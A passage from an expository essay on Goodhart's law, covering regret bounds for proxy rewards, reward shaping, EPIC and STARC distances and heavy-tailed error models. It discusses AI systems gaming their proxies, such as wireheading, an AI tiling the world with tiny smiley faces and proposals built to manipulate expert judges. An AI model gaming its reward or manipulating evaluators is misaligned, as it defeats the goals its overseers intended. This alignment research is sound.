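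In these formulas, ε measures the error in a total of rewards, whereas in the similar bound for reward errors it measures the error in a single reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100. An error of 1 in V* is 1% of that range, but it gives a bound of 198, which is more than the agent could lose.

Applying the bound for value errors to reward errors can therefore give a needlessly weak result. A reward error of 0.01 can change optimal values by up to 1. Putting that 1 into the bound for value errors gives 198, while the direct argument gives 2. The direct argument gives a tighter bound because an agent that plans with slightly wrong rewards still follows a coherent plan, whose proxy and true totals are within 1 of each other, whereas arbitrary errors in a value function can mislead the agent again at every step. *Model approximation* finds the same factor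 of 1/(1 − γ) between the two bounds and suggests that the bound for value errors could be tightened in such cases.

### Acting only when the gain is large enough

Zhu and colleagues' rule accepts a new policy only if its predicted advantage exceeds the possible error. A version of the rule applies to agents that reconsider at every step. Such an agent has a reference policy that it can always fall back on. In each state, it estimates how much it would gain by taking a different action now and following the reference policy afterwards. It deviates only if this estimate exceeds the sum of the certified errors on both actions and any error in estimating the gain itself. If these error bounds hold in every state the agent might reach, its expected total utility is at least as high as the reference policy's.

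With n steps left and rewards between 0 and 1, the certified error on one action's value is

nε_r + ½n(n − 1)ε_p.

Suppose both errors are 0.01. With 100 steps left, the error on each action is 50.5, so the agent needs a predicted gain above 101 to depart from the reference policy. The most it could gain is 100, so it follows the reference policy. With five steps left, a gain above 0.30 is enough. At the last step the threshold is 0.02, which equals the one-step bound of 2ε.

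Longer horizons also require more data. For a task with a finite number of states and known rewards, Zhu and colleagues calculate how many samples of each action's results are enough to certify an improvement. If the advantage stays the same size, doubling the horizon multiplies that number by about sixteen.

We may not be able to tell from the agent's own experience which kind of error to fix. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which a loss could come from poor planning, a bad model of the world or any mixture of the two, with identical observations in every case. The cases differ in what would have happened after actions the agent never took, so someone has to test those actions to tell the cases apart.

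### Large reward errors that cost nothing

Accuracy at every step is enough to keep the loss small, but it isn't necessary. Zhu and colleagues note that a model can get every transition completely wrong and still value every policy correctly. For example, a model might predict that a robot will enter the left-hand room whenever it really enters the right-hand one. This makes no difference if the two rooms offer the same rewards and opportunities.

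The best-known example for rewards is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. In this method they assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. When we add up these extra rewards with discounting, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. Only −Φ(starting state) remains. As long as the potentials are bounded, every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

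Suppose a cleaning robot has γ = 0.99, and we give the kitchen a potential of 1,000 and every other room a potential of 0. Entering the kitchen then adds 990 to the reward, staying there subtracts 10 per step, and leaving subtracts 1,000. A robot that starts elsewhere, enters the kitchen and stays there gains 990 and then loses 10 per step forever. Those losses total 1,000 when discounted to the step after entry, or 990 when discounted to the moment of entry, so they cancel the gain. The reward error is as large as 1,000 and the bound allows a regret of 200,000, but the actual regret is zero.

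In a task that stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state remains in the total reward, so designers have to set it to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an added reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and is not potential-based, it will change the optimal policy in some environment.

A useful measure of distance between rewards should therefore ignore shaping. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). For each state s, it takes the average reward m(s) for leaving s when the action and the next state are drawn at random from fixed distributions. With M as the average of m over all states, it replaces each reward by

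reward + γm(next state) − m(current state) − γM.

Shaping the reward also changes m, and this change exactly cancels the shaping. In the kitchen example, suppose the true reward is 0 everywhere and half of the randomly drawn states are in the kitchen. Then m is −505 in the kitchen and 495 elsewhere, and M is −5. The reward of 990 for entering the kitchen becomes 990 − 499.95 − 495 + 4.95 = 0.

EPIC then measures the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions over a reference distribution of transitions. Multiplying either function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. The distance is 0 if the two are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

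Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance. The multiple grows with the size of the true rewards and with 1/(1 − γ). It also grows with the density ratio, or how many times more often the optimal policies produce a given transition than the reference distribution does. If the agent often makes transitions that are very rare in the reference distribution, a small EPIC distance guarantees little.

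STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions introduced by Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), also uses the environment's transition probabilities. This lets it ignore another kind of harmless difference. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, moving a reward of 1 from one outcome to the other doesn't change the expected reward. After removing both kinds of difference, STARC rescales the two reward functions to a standard size and measures how far apart they are.

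Suppose the proxy rates a new policy at least as highly as an old one. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching to the new policy loses at most

U × (true total of the best policy − true total of the worst policy) × STARC distance,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the two reward functions. Since the bound is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, large rewards that every policy collects anyway can't inflate it.

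They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. The 2ε bound has no matching lower bound, as the kitchen example shows. If the STARC distance is large, there must be two policies where switching from one to the other greatly reduces the true reward without reducing the proxy reward. But the agent might never face that switch, so a large distance doesn't prove that the policy it chooses is bad. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses a closely related measure, the angle between the two reward functions after removing shaping, to decide when an agent should stop optimising its proxy.

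## Why is one large error worse than many small ones?

An agent that maximises a proxy chooses one option. Its regret depends on the proxy's errors on that option and on the truly best one, and both errors can be large even when the average error over all the options is small.

Suppose there are a million options, with true utilities spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy is exact on all of them except one, which is worth 0 but scores 1.1. The average error is 1.1 divided by a million, or 0.0000011. The agent picks that option and gets 0 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

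If the proxy is instead wrong by up to 0.05 on every option, its average error can be about 45,000 times larger than before, but the regret is at most 0.1.

A bad option can score highest on the proxy only if the proxy's errors are large. For an option with true utility u to score highest, the errors must close the gap of 1 − u between it and the best option, which is also the utility the agent loses by choosing it. Errors of 0.05 can close a gap of at most 0.1, by overrating one option and underrating the other, so they can only promote options that are nearly as good as the best. Promoting a worthless option takes errors that add up to at least 1. Once a proxy has made errors that large, its accuracy on the other 999,998 options doesn't help.

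An error slightly too small to change the agent's choice causes no regret. If the proxy had assigned the worthless option 0.99 instead of 1.1, the agent would have chosen the option worth 1.

### Maximisation selects for overrating

A proxy score is the true utility plus the error, so an agent that looks for the highest score will favour options that are good, overrated or both, and it can't tell which. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's Curse*, also the title of an article, for the tendency of a powerful agent that maximises a proxy to in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value. This happens even if the agent has no ill will and doesn't know that the errors exist.

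We can see the effect by letting the agent examine only a random sample of the million options and take the one with the highest score.

| Options examined | Chance of finding the flawed option | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

Searching longer helps up to about a thousand options, because the agent finds better options and almost never finds the flawed one. After that, the agent gains little from searching, and the risk of finding the flawed option keeps growing. If the error were at most 0.05 on every option, the agent could never choose an option whose true utility was more than 0.1 below that of another it had found. In this example ε is 1.1, so the corresponding bound is 2.2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

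In a comment under *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, alignment researcher Abram Demski calls uniform bounds unrealistic in many cases, because he expects real proxies to be very wrong in a few situations, such as wireheading, where the agent games the proxy entirely. He suggests that quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options, would do better than maximisers.

Underrating does much less damage than overrating. If the proxy scores a single bad option 1.1 too low, nothing changes, since the agent wasn't going to choose it anyway. If it scores the best option 1.1 too low, the agent takes the runner-up, which is worth only 0.000001 less. Underrating one option causes a large loss only when no other option is worth nearly as much. Underrating alone could reduce the agent's true utility to 0 only if the proxy underrated every option worth more than 0, whereas overrating one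 option is enough.

Yudkowsky gives an example with a similar asymmetry. An AI trained to maximise smiles as a proxy for happiness might produce vast numbers of molecule-sized smiley faces, which involve no happiness at all. An AI that maximised happiness would still do fairly well on the smile count, because it would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though perhaps only one for every 10³⁰ that were possible.

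### Which errors have to be small?

Langlois makes use of this asymmetry in *Bounding Goodhart's Law*. He replaces the uniform bound with two weaker conditions:

U(x*) − U'(x*) ≤ ε

U'(x') − U(x') ≤ ε

The regret is at most 2ε as long as the proxy doesn't underrate the best option by more than ε or overrate the chosen option by more than ε, because the proof of the bound uses only these two errors. The proxy can underrate every other option by any amount. It can even overrate other options, as long as the agent doesn't choose them.

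Langlois concludes that we should err on the low side when we lack information about an option. For example, suppose a publisher offers the school a reading course that nobody has tried. If the forecast is too low, the school will at worst miss a better course and still buy the best of the ones it knows, whereas a forecast that is too high can lead it to buy a useless one. This caution has to be selective, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the choice unchanged.

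The condition on the chosen option is easier to check, since we can examine what the agent chose, but harder to satisfy, because the agent favours options with high scores, even when those scores are wrong. Suppose a hundred worthless options score above 1. Each time we find that the agent's choice is worthless and correct its score, the agent moves on to the next one, so we have to make a hundred corrections before it picks something good.

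The condition on the best option, x*, is hard to check because we usually don't know what x* is. Langlois points out that we can replace x* with any option y we know, such as what a competent person would do. If the proxy doesn't underrate y by more than ε, the same proof shows that the agent's choice is at most 2ε worse than y, and it may be much better.

Langlois sketches a way to use these conditions. Assume we can find out the true reward for things that people actually do. We fit a proxy that doesn't underrate any of them and find the policy that maximises it. Then we lower the proxy's reward for whatever that policy does, collect more human examples, make sure the proxy doesn't underrate those either, and repeat. If the proxy eventually neither underrates what people do nor overrates what the policy does, the policy is at least as good as the human one. Langlois calls this a very flawed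 proposal and offers it only as an illustration. One difficulty is that it corrects false scores only after a policy has found them, so with enough false scores the process could take a very long time.

### A small mistake in the goal can be a large error in utility

In Langlois's number-line example, one proxy moves the reward from the point 1 to the point 0.999, so an agent that optimises it gets a true reward of 0. Langlois compares this with a proxy that gives a reward of 0.999 at the point 1, 0.001 at the point 0.999, and −10 at the point 2.

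| Point | True reward | Reward moved to 0.999 | Reward with −10 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that maximises the proxy with −10 in it goes to the point 1 and loses nothing, even though this proxy is far worse by the uniform measure. Its largest error is 10, so the 2ε bound allows a loss of 20, although the loss can't exceed 1 when rewards range from 0 to 1. The error of −10 does no harm because it lowers the score of a point that was already worthless. The proxy underrates the best point by 0.001 and overrates no point by more than 0.001, so the one-sided conditions guarantee a loss of at most 0.002.

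The proxy that moves the reward to 0.999 violates both conditions, because both errors are 1. Langlois says that approximating a sparse reward means deciding what to value, not how much to value it. Slightly misjudging the value of the right thing does little harm, but an optimiser can lose all the true reward if the proxy gives a high value to the wrong thing.

Moving the peak by 0.001 would be a small mistake if the true reward changed gradually. Suppose the reward were 1 − |x − 1|, which falls off steadily on either side of 1. Moving this function 0.001 to the left would change the reward at any point by at most 0.001, and the agent would lose 0.001. In general, if the true utilities of any two options differ by at most K times the distance between them, moving the function by a distance d creates an error and a regret that are each at most Kd. In Langlois's example, the reward jumps from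 0 to 1 with no distance in between, so no K is large enough.

Everyday goals differ in the same way. An oven that is one degree too hot still bakes the bread, but a phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger. We therefore have to judge the size of a mistake in a goal by how much it changes the value of the options, especially those that end up with high scores, rather than by how small it looks in the goal's description.

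### Is Goodhart's law about generalisation or approximation?

In his 2023 comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objects that its mathematical formulation misses the central problem. He writes that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation, because under the 2ε bound, maximising a proxy can go badly wrong only if the proxy is far off somewhere.

His first example is the story of the snake bounty in colonial India. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of success while people were killing wild ones, but once people started farming snakes, it no longer measured anything the British wanted. His second is that Soviet planners rewarded nail factories for the number of nails they produced, and the factories turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless nails.

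Suppose a planner had compared a hundred factories before introducing the reward, and had found that the number of nails predicted their usefulness to within 2%. All hundred were making nails of ordinary size, because nobody had a reason to make tiny ones. The 2% figure would have been correct for those factories, but it wouldn't have applied to the tiny nails that the reward made attractive to produce.

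Wentworth objects that the paper by Karwowski and colleagues limits the angle between the proxy reward and the true one, which he regards as assuming that the proxy approximates the true reward. A co-author replied that the two sides mean different things by "close". The paper's angle gives every combination of state and action equal weight, whereas people usually judge closeness on the behaviour they have seen so far, such as killing wild snakes. Two rewards can agree almost perfectly on that behaviour and still be far apart by the paper's measure. As the agent optimises, its behaviour changes and the apparent agreement disappears.

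Another commenter's example from a Mario game shows how this can happen. One reward gives a point for every step to the right, and another gives a point for falling into a pit. An agent that presses buttons at random stays near the start and gets little of either. When it learns to move right, it falls into the pit more often and both rewards go up. The two rewards stop rising together only when it learns to jump over the pit.

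The author's reply explains the snake bounty well, but equal weights don't remove the problem of a single large error. In the million-option example, the angle between the proxy and the true utility is only about 0.2 degrees after we subtract each function's average, yet an agent that maximises the proxy still loses everything. This doesn't refute the paper's method, which stops optimising before it reaches the maximum. But a small angle alone doesn't make a proxy safe to maximise, because the proxy can agree with the true utility on most options and still be disastrously wrong about one.

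The flawed option among the million doesn't have to be unfamiliar, though the word "generalisation" also suggests that the proxy fails in some unfamiliar regime, as it does with snake farms. The option could look just like its neighbours and have the wrong proxy value because someone mistyped one number. Wentworth's argument covers that case too, since it only requires the proxy to be far off somewhere.

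### Which kinds of Goodhart failure does a uniform bound exclude?

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart failures by cause, but the 2ε bound depends only on the size of the errors. A uniform bound rules out a kind of failure if that failure can do serious damage only when some error exceeds ε.

An ε bound on the proxy's error doesn't exclude regressional Goodhart, but it limits the loss. Scott Garrabrant first proposed the four kinds of Goodhart effect in a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, where he illustrates them with basketball. Height helps, but the best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties probably wouldn't be as good. Selecting on height also selects for people who are tall without being skilled. If estimates of ability based on height are never off by more than ε, the tallest player is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

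Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign kind and advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway, because it still has the best expected result. But that advice depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising the proxy can become harmful when its errors have long tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the errors also depend on the goal.

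A uniform bound that covers the extremes rules out serious failures there. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk. A proxy that predicts basketball ability from height would greatly overrate him, so it isn't within a small ε of true ability everywhere.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two types. In one, people fit a simple formula to limited data, and the terms they left out become important at the extremes. For example, suppose x units of fertiliser raise a crop's value by 10x − x², and a farmer can use up to 10 units. In trials with half a unit or less, the formula 10x is never wrong by more than 0.25. A farmer who maximises it will use all 10 units, where the formula is wrong by 100, and gain nothing. Using 5 units would have gained 25.

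In the other type, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant below some threshold, and the proxy plus another constant above it. An agent that crosses the threshold can lose at most the difference between the two constants, which is at most 2ε if both are between −ε and +ε.

Garrabrant also shows how optimising a proxy that correlates well with the goal can lead to a bad outcome with no change in the underlying pattern. Suppose the two are strongly correlated across ordinary options, but the only feasible options are those whose proxy and goal values lie inside a circle. With a correlation of 0.9, a standard deviation of 1 for both quantities and a radius of 10, the two typically differ by less than half a unit. As the agent examines more options, the goal rises with the proxy until it reaches about 6.7, at the edge of the circle. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by following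 the edge, which lowers the goal until the proxy is 10 and the goal is 0. The error there is 10, which a small uniform bound would rule out.

Whether a uniform bound rules out causal failures depends on what we count as an option. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. If each option is a complete building plan with all its consequences, a proxy based on the old wind speeds overrates the plan with too many windmills. A uniform bound over all plans rules out large errors of this kind. But if the bound covers only the value of each outcome, the regulator could value electricity perfectly and still mispredict how much a plan would produce. The bound wouldn't limit the loss from that mistake.

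Adversarial failures work in a similar way, except that other people create the error. A bound on the snake bounty's error excludes snake farms if it covers everything people will do in response to the bounty, but not if it was measured before the bounty was announced. Garrabrant remarks that an adversary can manipulate a few extreme cases more easily than all of them. In the million-option example, an opponent needs to inflate only one score.

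An opponent can also do damage that regret doesn't measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe cases where another agent selects first and the regulator chooses from what is left. Regret measures how far the regulator's choice falls short of the best option still available, so it can be zero even when the other agent has already removed the good options and the result is terrible.

### Was Manheim right that the bound covers only one kind?

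The bound also covers some adversarial failures, so Manheim goes too far when he claims, in a comment under *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, that the result applies only to regressional ones. In another of Garrabrant's basketball examples, the failure is adversarial because players who want a professional contract may lie about their height. Suppose a team wants the tallest player, and scouts would notice any lie of more than two inches. Every error is then between 0 and 2 inches, so a team that picks the player with the greatest reported height gets someone at most two inches shorter than the tallest one available.

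The four categories also don't match the cases where a uniform bound exists. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a later forum post, points out that Garrabrant defines regressional failures statistically and adversarial ones by the agents involved. Neither definition limits the size of the error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional failures, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Such noise has no maximum size, so no ε bounds the error for every option that might turn up, even though regressional failures are the one kind that Manheim thought the bound covered.

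## What if the errors are random and have no cap?

An agent compares only a finite number n of options. Even if random errors have no maximum size, we can calculate how large the largest of n errors is likely to be, and this gives a version of the bound that needs no cap.

Suppose the error on each option is a random draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The sharper form of the one-step bound still holds for every set of draws:

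regret ≤ e(x') − e(x*).

The error on the best option, e(x*), averages zero because true utility alone determines which option is best. The error on the chosen option averages above zero because the agent favours overrated options, but it can't exceed the largest of the n errors. The expected regret is therefore at most the expected value of the largest error.

To bound that value, take any positive number s. The quantity exp(s × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(s × error) over all n options, because every term is positive and the largest error supplies one of them. For a normal error each term averages exp(s²σ²/2), so the sum averages n times that. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so we can take logarithms and divide by s:

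expected largest error ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2 ln n)/σ, which gives

expected regret ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

This is about 5.3σ for a million options and 7.4σ for a trillion. The bound holds even if the errors on different options are correlated. If some options have noisier scores than others, σ is the largest of the standard deviations.

The regret can come fairly close to this bound. Suppose one option is worth 4σ and a million others are worth nothing. The largest error among the million averages about 4.9σ, so the agent picks a worthless option about 80% of the time and the expected regret is about 3.2σ. But if the true utilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.1, the best of a million options is worth about 4.86 on average and the chosen one about 4.84. The agent loses about 0.02, while the bound is 0.53.

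### How much depends on the tail?

The slow growth comes from the normal distribution's thin tail. A normal error that is already above 4σ has less than a 1% chance of being above 5σ. By contrast, under a Pareto law with exponent 2 and scale 1, the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t² for any t above 1, so an error that is already above 400 has a 64% chance of being above 500.

The table shows roughly how large the worst error gets, in units of σ for the normal distribution, the mean for the exponential and the smallest possible error for the Pareto.

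| Options searched | Normal, √(2 ln n) | Exponential, ln n | Pareto with exponent 2, √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 7 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 7.4 | 28 | 1,000,000 |

The Pareto law is heavy-tailed, so extreme values are more frequent than under any exponential law. With such errors, an agent that searches a million options will probably find one that the proxy overrates by about a thousand times the scale, even though the average error is twice the scale.

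### Is the slow growth reassuring?

People often cite Goodhart's Curse to claim that a superintelligent AI with a slightly noisy utility function would do terribly, because it searches so many options. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, a user called satchlj questioned this, pointing out that with normal errors the expected regret is only about σ√(2 ln n), which grows slowly even if the number of options, n, grows exponentially with intelligence. Smarter agents might also build more accurate proxies. Squaring the number of options raises the bound by a factor of √2, so cutting σ by just under 30% would cancel the increase.

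One commenter agreed with the mathematics but thought its conditions were unrealistic, and recommended bounded reward functions or quantilizers instead. Another asked why the errors should be normally distributed, since a more intelligent agent would find stranger edge cases where the proxy is further off. A third, who also objected that errors compound, argued that a normal distribution fitted to thousands of uneventful seconds of standing would put the consequences of a fall many standard deviations from the mean.

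We can easily answer the objection about compounding by treating each option as a complete plan and σ as the standard deviation of the error in a plan's total. An agent that makes 100 choices between two actions then has 2¹⁰⁰ plans, and the bound is about 11.8σ. But the objection to the normal distribution is serious. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of one above 10σ is about one in 10²³, so a single fall that produces such an error is strong evidence that the distribution isn't normal.

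satchlj granted that normal errors are a strong assumption, but defended it as more realistic than almost no error, because it asks only that the errors have almost no tails. In one reply satchlj still thought the result might be slightly good news. An edit at the top of the post is more pessimistic and says simply that Goodhart's Curse is bad, though it's useful to know exactly when.

### When does hard selection still find good options?

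In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) worked out when optimising a proxy is bad, under the simplifying assumption that an option's error is independent of its true utility. In their model, we draw options at random and keep only those with a proxy score of at least t. They ask what happens to the average true utility of these options as t rises without limit.

If the error has a tail lighter than exponential, as normal and bounded errors do, and the true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility also rises without limit. To reach a score of t, an option worth less than some level c needs an error above t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for an option worth more than c + 1. With normal errors, the larger error becomes less and less likely relative to the smaller one as t rises. An error is about 110 times less likely to exceed 5σ than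 4σ, and about 15,000 times less likely to exceed 10σ than 9σ. The share of the options we keep that are worth less than c therefore shrinks towards zero as t rises, however high c is.

With heavy-tailed errors, an already large error is only slightly less likely to be one unit larger. Under the Pareto law above, an option worth 0 scores above 1,000 with probability 1/1,000². An option worth 3 needs an error above 997, which is only 0.6% more likely. Selecting for high scores therefore barely favours the better option, and the options we keep are about as good as options picked at random.

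Thomas and Kwa prove that the average true utility returns to the average over all the options if two conditions hold. First, the errors must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. Second, the tail of the true utility must be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a linear factor.

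The decline can follow a long period of improvement. Suppose true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors follow the Pareto law scaled down by a factor of 100, so the average error is only 0.02.

| Proxy score at least | Share of options | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 680 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 in 23,000 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.2 |
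| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.02 |

With a cutoff score of up to about 4, most of the options that pass are good. Above that, good options become rare much faster than large errors do. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, the options that scored at least 10 would be worth about 10.

Suppose true utility and the error both have heavy tails. If utility's tail is heavier by a wide enough margin, nearly all of a very high proxy score comes from true utility. If the two tails are equally heavy, a very high score comes almost entirely from either utility or error, and each is equally likely.

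Thomas and Kwa call the return to average "catastrophic Goodhart", and a commenter objected that ending up where we started isn't a catastrophe. If the error is independent of the true value, selecting for a high score can't make the average true value any lower than it was at the start. For any fixed error a, keeping options that score at least t means keeping those worth at least t − a, which can't lower their average value. A reply under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explained that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses one skill while learning another. It added that an average outcome may still be terrible if it means a very capable system puts the world into a random state. Either way, the regret is unlimited, because the best available option gets better as the search widens and the chosen one doesn't.

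A common safeguard in AI training is a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty doesn't remove the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

### Does the proxy have to be accurate everywhere?

In a comment under the dialogue about human ratings, Kwa replied that Wentworth wasn't quite right to require approximate accuracy everywhere. An agent that selects very hard for a high proxy score can still get unlimited true utility if utility has a heavier tail than the error, or if both have light tails and are independent.

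Kwa is right that accuracy everywhere isn't necessary. Normally distributed errors exceed any cap on some options if there are enough options, yet selection works in his model. This is consistent with the 2ε bound, which establishes only that uniform accuracy is sufficient. But his alternative replaces a condition on the size of the errors with a condition on how they relate to utility, which may be no easier to satisfy.

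Another commenter objected to writing the proxy as true utility plus an error, because this suggests that the true utility is always present in the score and the error merely disturbs it. Even a proxy unrelated to the true utility can be written this way, by calling the difference between them the error. Options with high proxy scores will then tend to have large errors, because the error is computed from the score, and the error won't be independent of the true utility either. The commenter thought real proxies were like this in unfamiliar situations, where any earlier agreement with the true utility turns out to have been a coincidence.

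Kwa agreed that independence was probably the biggest weakness of the work. He defended the sum as natural when the proxy leaves out some part of what we value, or includes ways to trick whoever is judging. He also hoped to prove similar results from the weaker assumption that the errors average zero at every level of true utility.

Unbiased errors aren't enough on their own, though. An exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* is to construct an unbiased proxy that leads to outcomes worse than random. For example, suppose true utility is positive or negative with equal chance, and larger values in either direction are exponentially rarer. The proxy is exact for every option worth 0 or more. For an option with negative utility u, a coin toss decides whether the error is u² − u (heads) or its negative (tails), so the errors average zero. Heads gives a score of u², so an option worth −10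 scores 100. To score at least 100, an option needs either a true utility of at least 100 (a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁴) or a true utility of −10 or less and a toss of heads (about 1 in 90,000). These options are worth −11 on average, compared with 0 for an option chosen at random.

Light tails don't rescue the result either. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers true utility with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent of utility, the chosen option gets better as the search widens, and the best-scoring of a million options is worth about 2.2 on average. Now make the proxy exact for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1, and leave the other errors alone. The proxy has become more accurate, but mediocre options with large errors now beat the good ones, which no longer get any lucky errors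 of their own. The best-scoring of a million options is worth only about 0.6, and however wide the search, that figure never gets above 1. (The comment puts the limit at 0, but it is 1, because among the mediocre options those worth nearly 1 need slightly smaller errors.)

The σ√(2 ln n) bound holds in this example too, with σ = 2. For a million options, the bound on expected regret is 10.5, and the actual regret is about 4.3. But the best option is worth only about 4.9, so the agent loses nearly all of the possible gain. The slow growth that satchlj found reassuring doesn't help here, because the value of the best option grows just as slowly.

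Thomas and Kwa expect error and utility to be related in practice, because more ambitious plans have larger effects and are also harder to judge. They therefore expect extreme errors to be most common where utilities are extreme. They mention formal proofs as an exception, since a computer can check even a brilliant one. A commenter had a different reason for thinking it implausible that error and utility are independent. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The error in that proposal's score would not be random, because someone designed the proposal to score highly.

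### Useless or harmful?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish optimisation that stops helping from optimisation that does damage. They look at the correlation between the proxy and the true utility among the top-scoring fraction α of options. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation falls to near zero as α shrinks, and a strong one if it becomes negative. Most of their results assume that error and utility are independent, as do those of Thomas and Kwa.

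Let r be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true utility. When both are normal, the correlation among the top fraction α is approximately

1 / (r√(2 ln(1/α) − ln(2 ln(1/α)) − ln 2π))

for very small α. If r is 1, the correlation over all options is about 0.71. The formula gives about 0.21 among the top millionth and 0.14 among the top million-millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the proxy safe as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2r²)). For r = 0.1, that permits selecting the best option out of about 5 × 10²¹.

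When r = 1, raising the cut-off still raises the average true utility, even though score and true utility are only weakly correlated among the top options. On average, half of any very high score is true utility, so an option with a score of 10 is worth about 5 and one with a score of 14 about 7. The correlation is low because nearly all of the top millionth have scores just above the cut-off, and such small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in true utility.

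If the error is exponential, the average true utility of the options that pass levels off as the cut-off rises. Suppose true utility is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error has a mean of 0.1. Once the cut-off is high enough that every option needs some error to pass, that average stays at 0.90 however much further the cut-off rises.

With a power-law error, the average true utility of the options that pass first rises with the threshold, then falls back to 0.5, the average of all the options. While it falls, score and true utility are negatively correlated among the options that pass. This happens because options with lower true utility need a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to overshoot it. For one of the laws in the paper, options with a true utility of 0 that score above 3 have an average score of 5, while those with a true utility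 of 1 average about 4.3.

If true utility also follows a power law, the harm can start much later. In one case, where r is 1/256 and utility has a thinner tail than the error, it starts only when the agent selects about one option in four million. If utility has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options rises towards 1.

In one theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the assumption that the error is independent of true utility, to see how bad the outcome can be. The best options in their example are worth 0, and worse ones are exponentially rarer. At every level of true utility, the errors average zero and have the same variance. But the tail of the error is slightly heavier for worse options, so bad options make up a growing share of those with extremely high scores. As the score needed for selection rises, the average true utility of the selected options falls without limit.

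True utility falls only slowly as the proxy score rises. Ignoring constants, options with a score of x, measured in units of the error's scale, have a true utility of about 1 − √(ln x), which is about −2.7 for a score of a million and −4.3 for a score of a trillion.

Majka and El-Mhamdi allow error and utility to depend on each other throughout. They define the strong case as one in which the expected true utility falls to its minimum as the proxy score approaches its maximum. In the other two cases, as Maier and colleagues describe them, further optimisation either still helps (the benign case) or achieves nothing (the weak case).

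Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, among other settings, an error and a utility that are jointly normal but correlated. The expected true utility is then a straight-line function of the proxy score, with a slope equal to the covariance of U and U' divided by the variance of U'. Because the slope is constant, a proxy that is positively correlated with true utility over all options stays useful however hard the agent selects, while selecting for a negatively correlated proxy is harmful from the start. So under joint normality, dependence alone can't make a good proxy turn bad at the extremes, which is what people usually mean by Goodhart's law.

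Maier and colleagues argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that we can't write down what people want, so we can't know the tail of the error, and that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their argument rests on the missing dimensions, because not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy. Neth's agent, which traded away beauty for happiness, shows how missing dimensions can matter, although its errors weren't random.

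## What can be guaranteed if the proxy is accurate only on average?

For an agent that simply maximises its proxy, a small average error guarantees very little. Let δ now stand for the average error under some reference distribution (earlier it was the optimiser's shortfall), and let p(x) be the probability of option x under that distribution. The option adds p(x) × |e(x)| to the average. This can't be more than the whole average, so

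|e(x)| ≤ δ/p(x).

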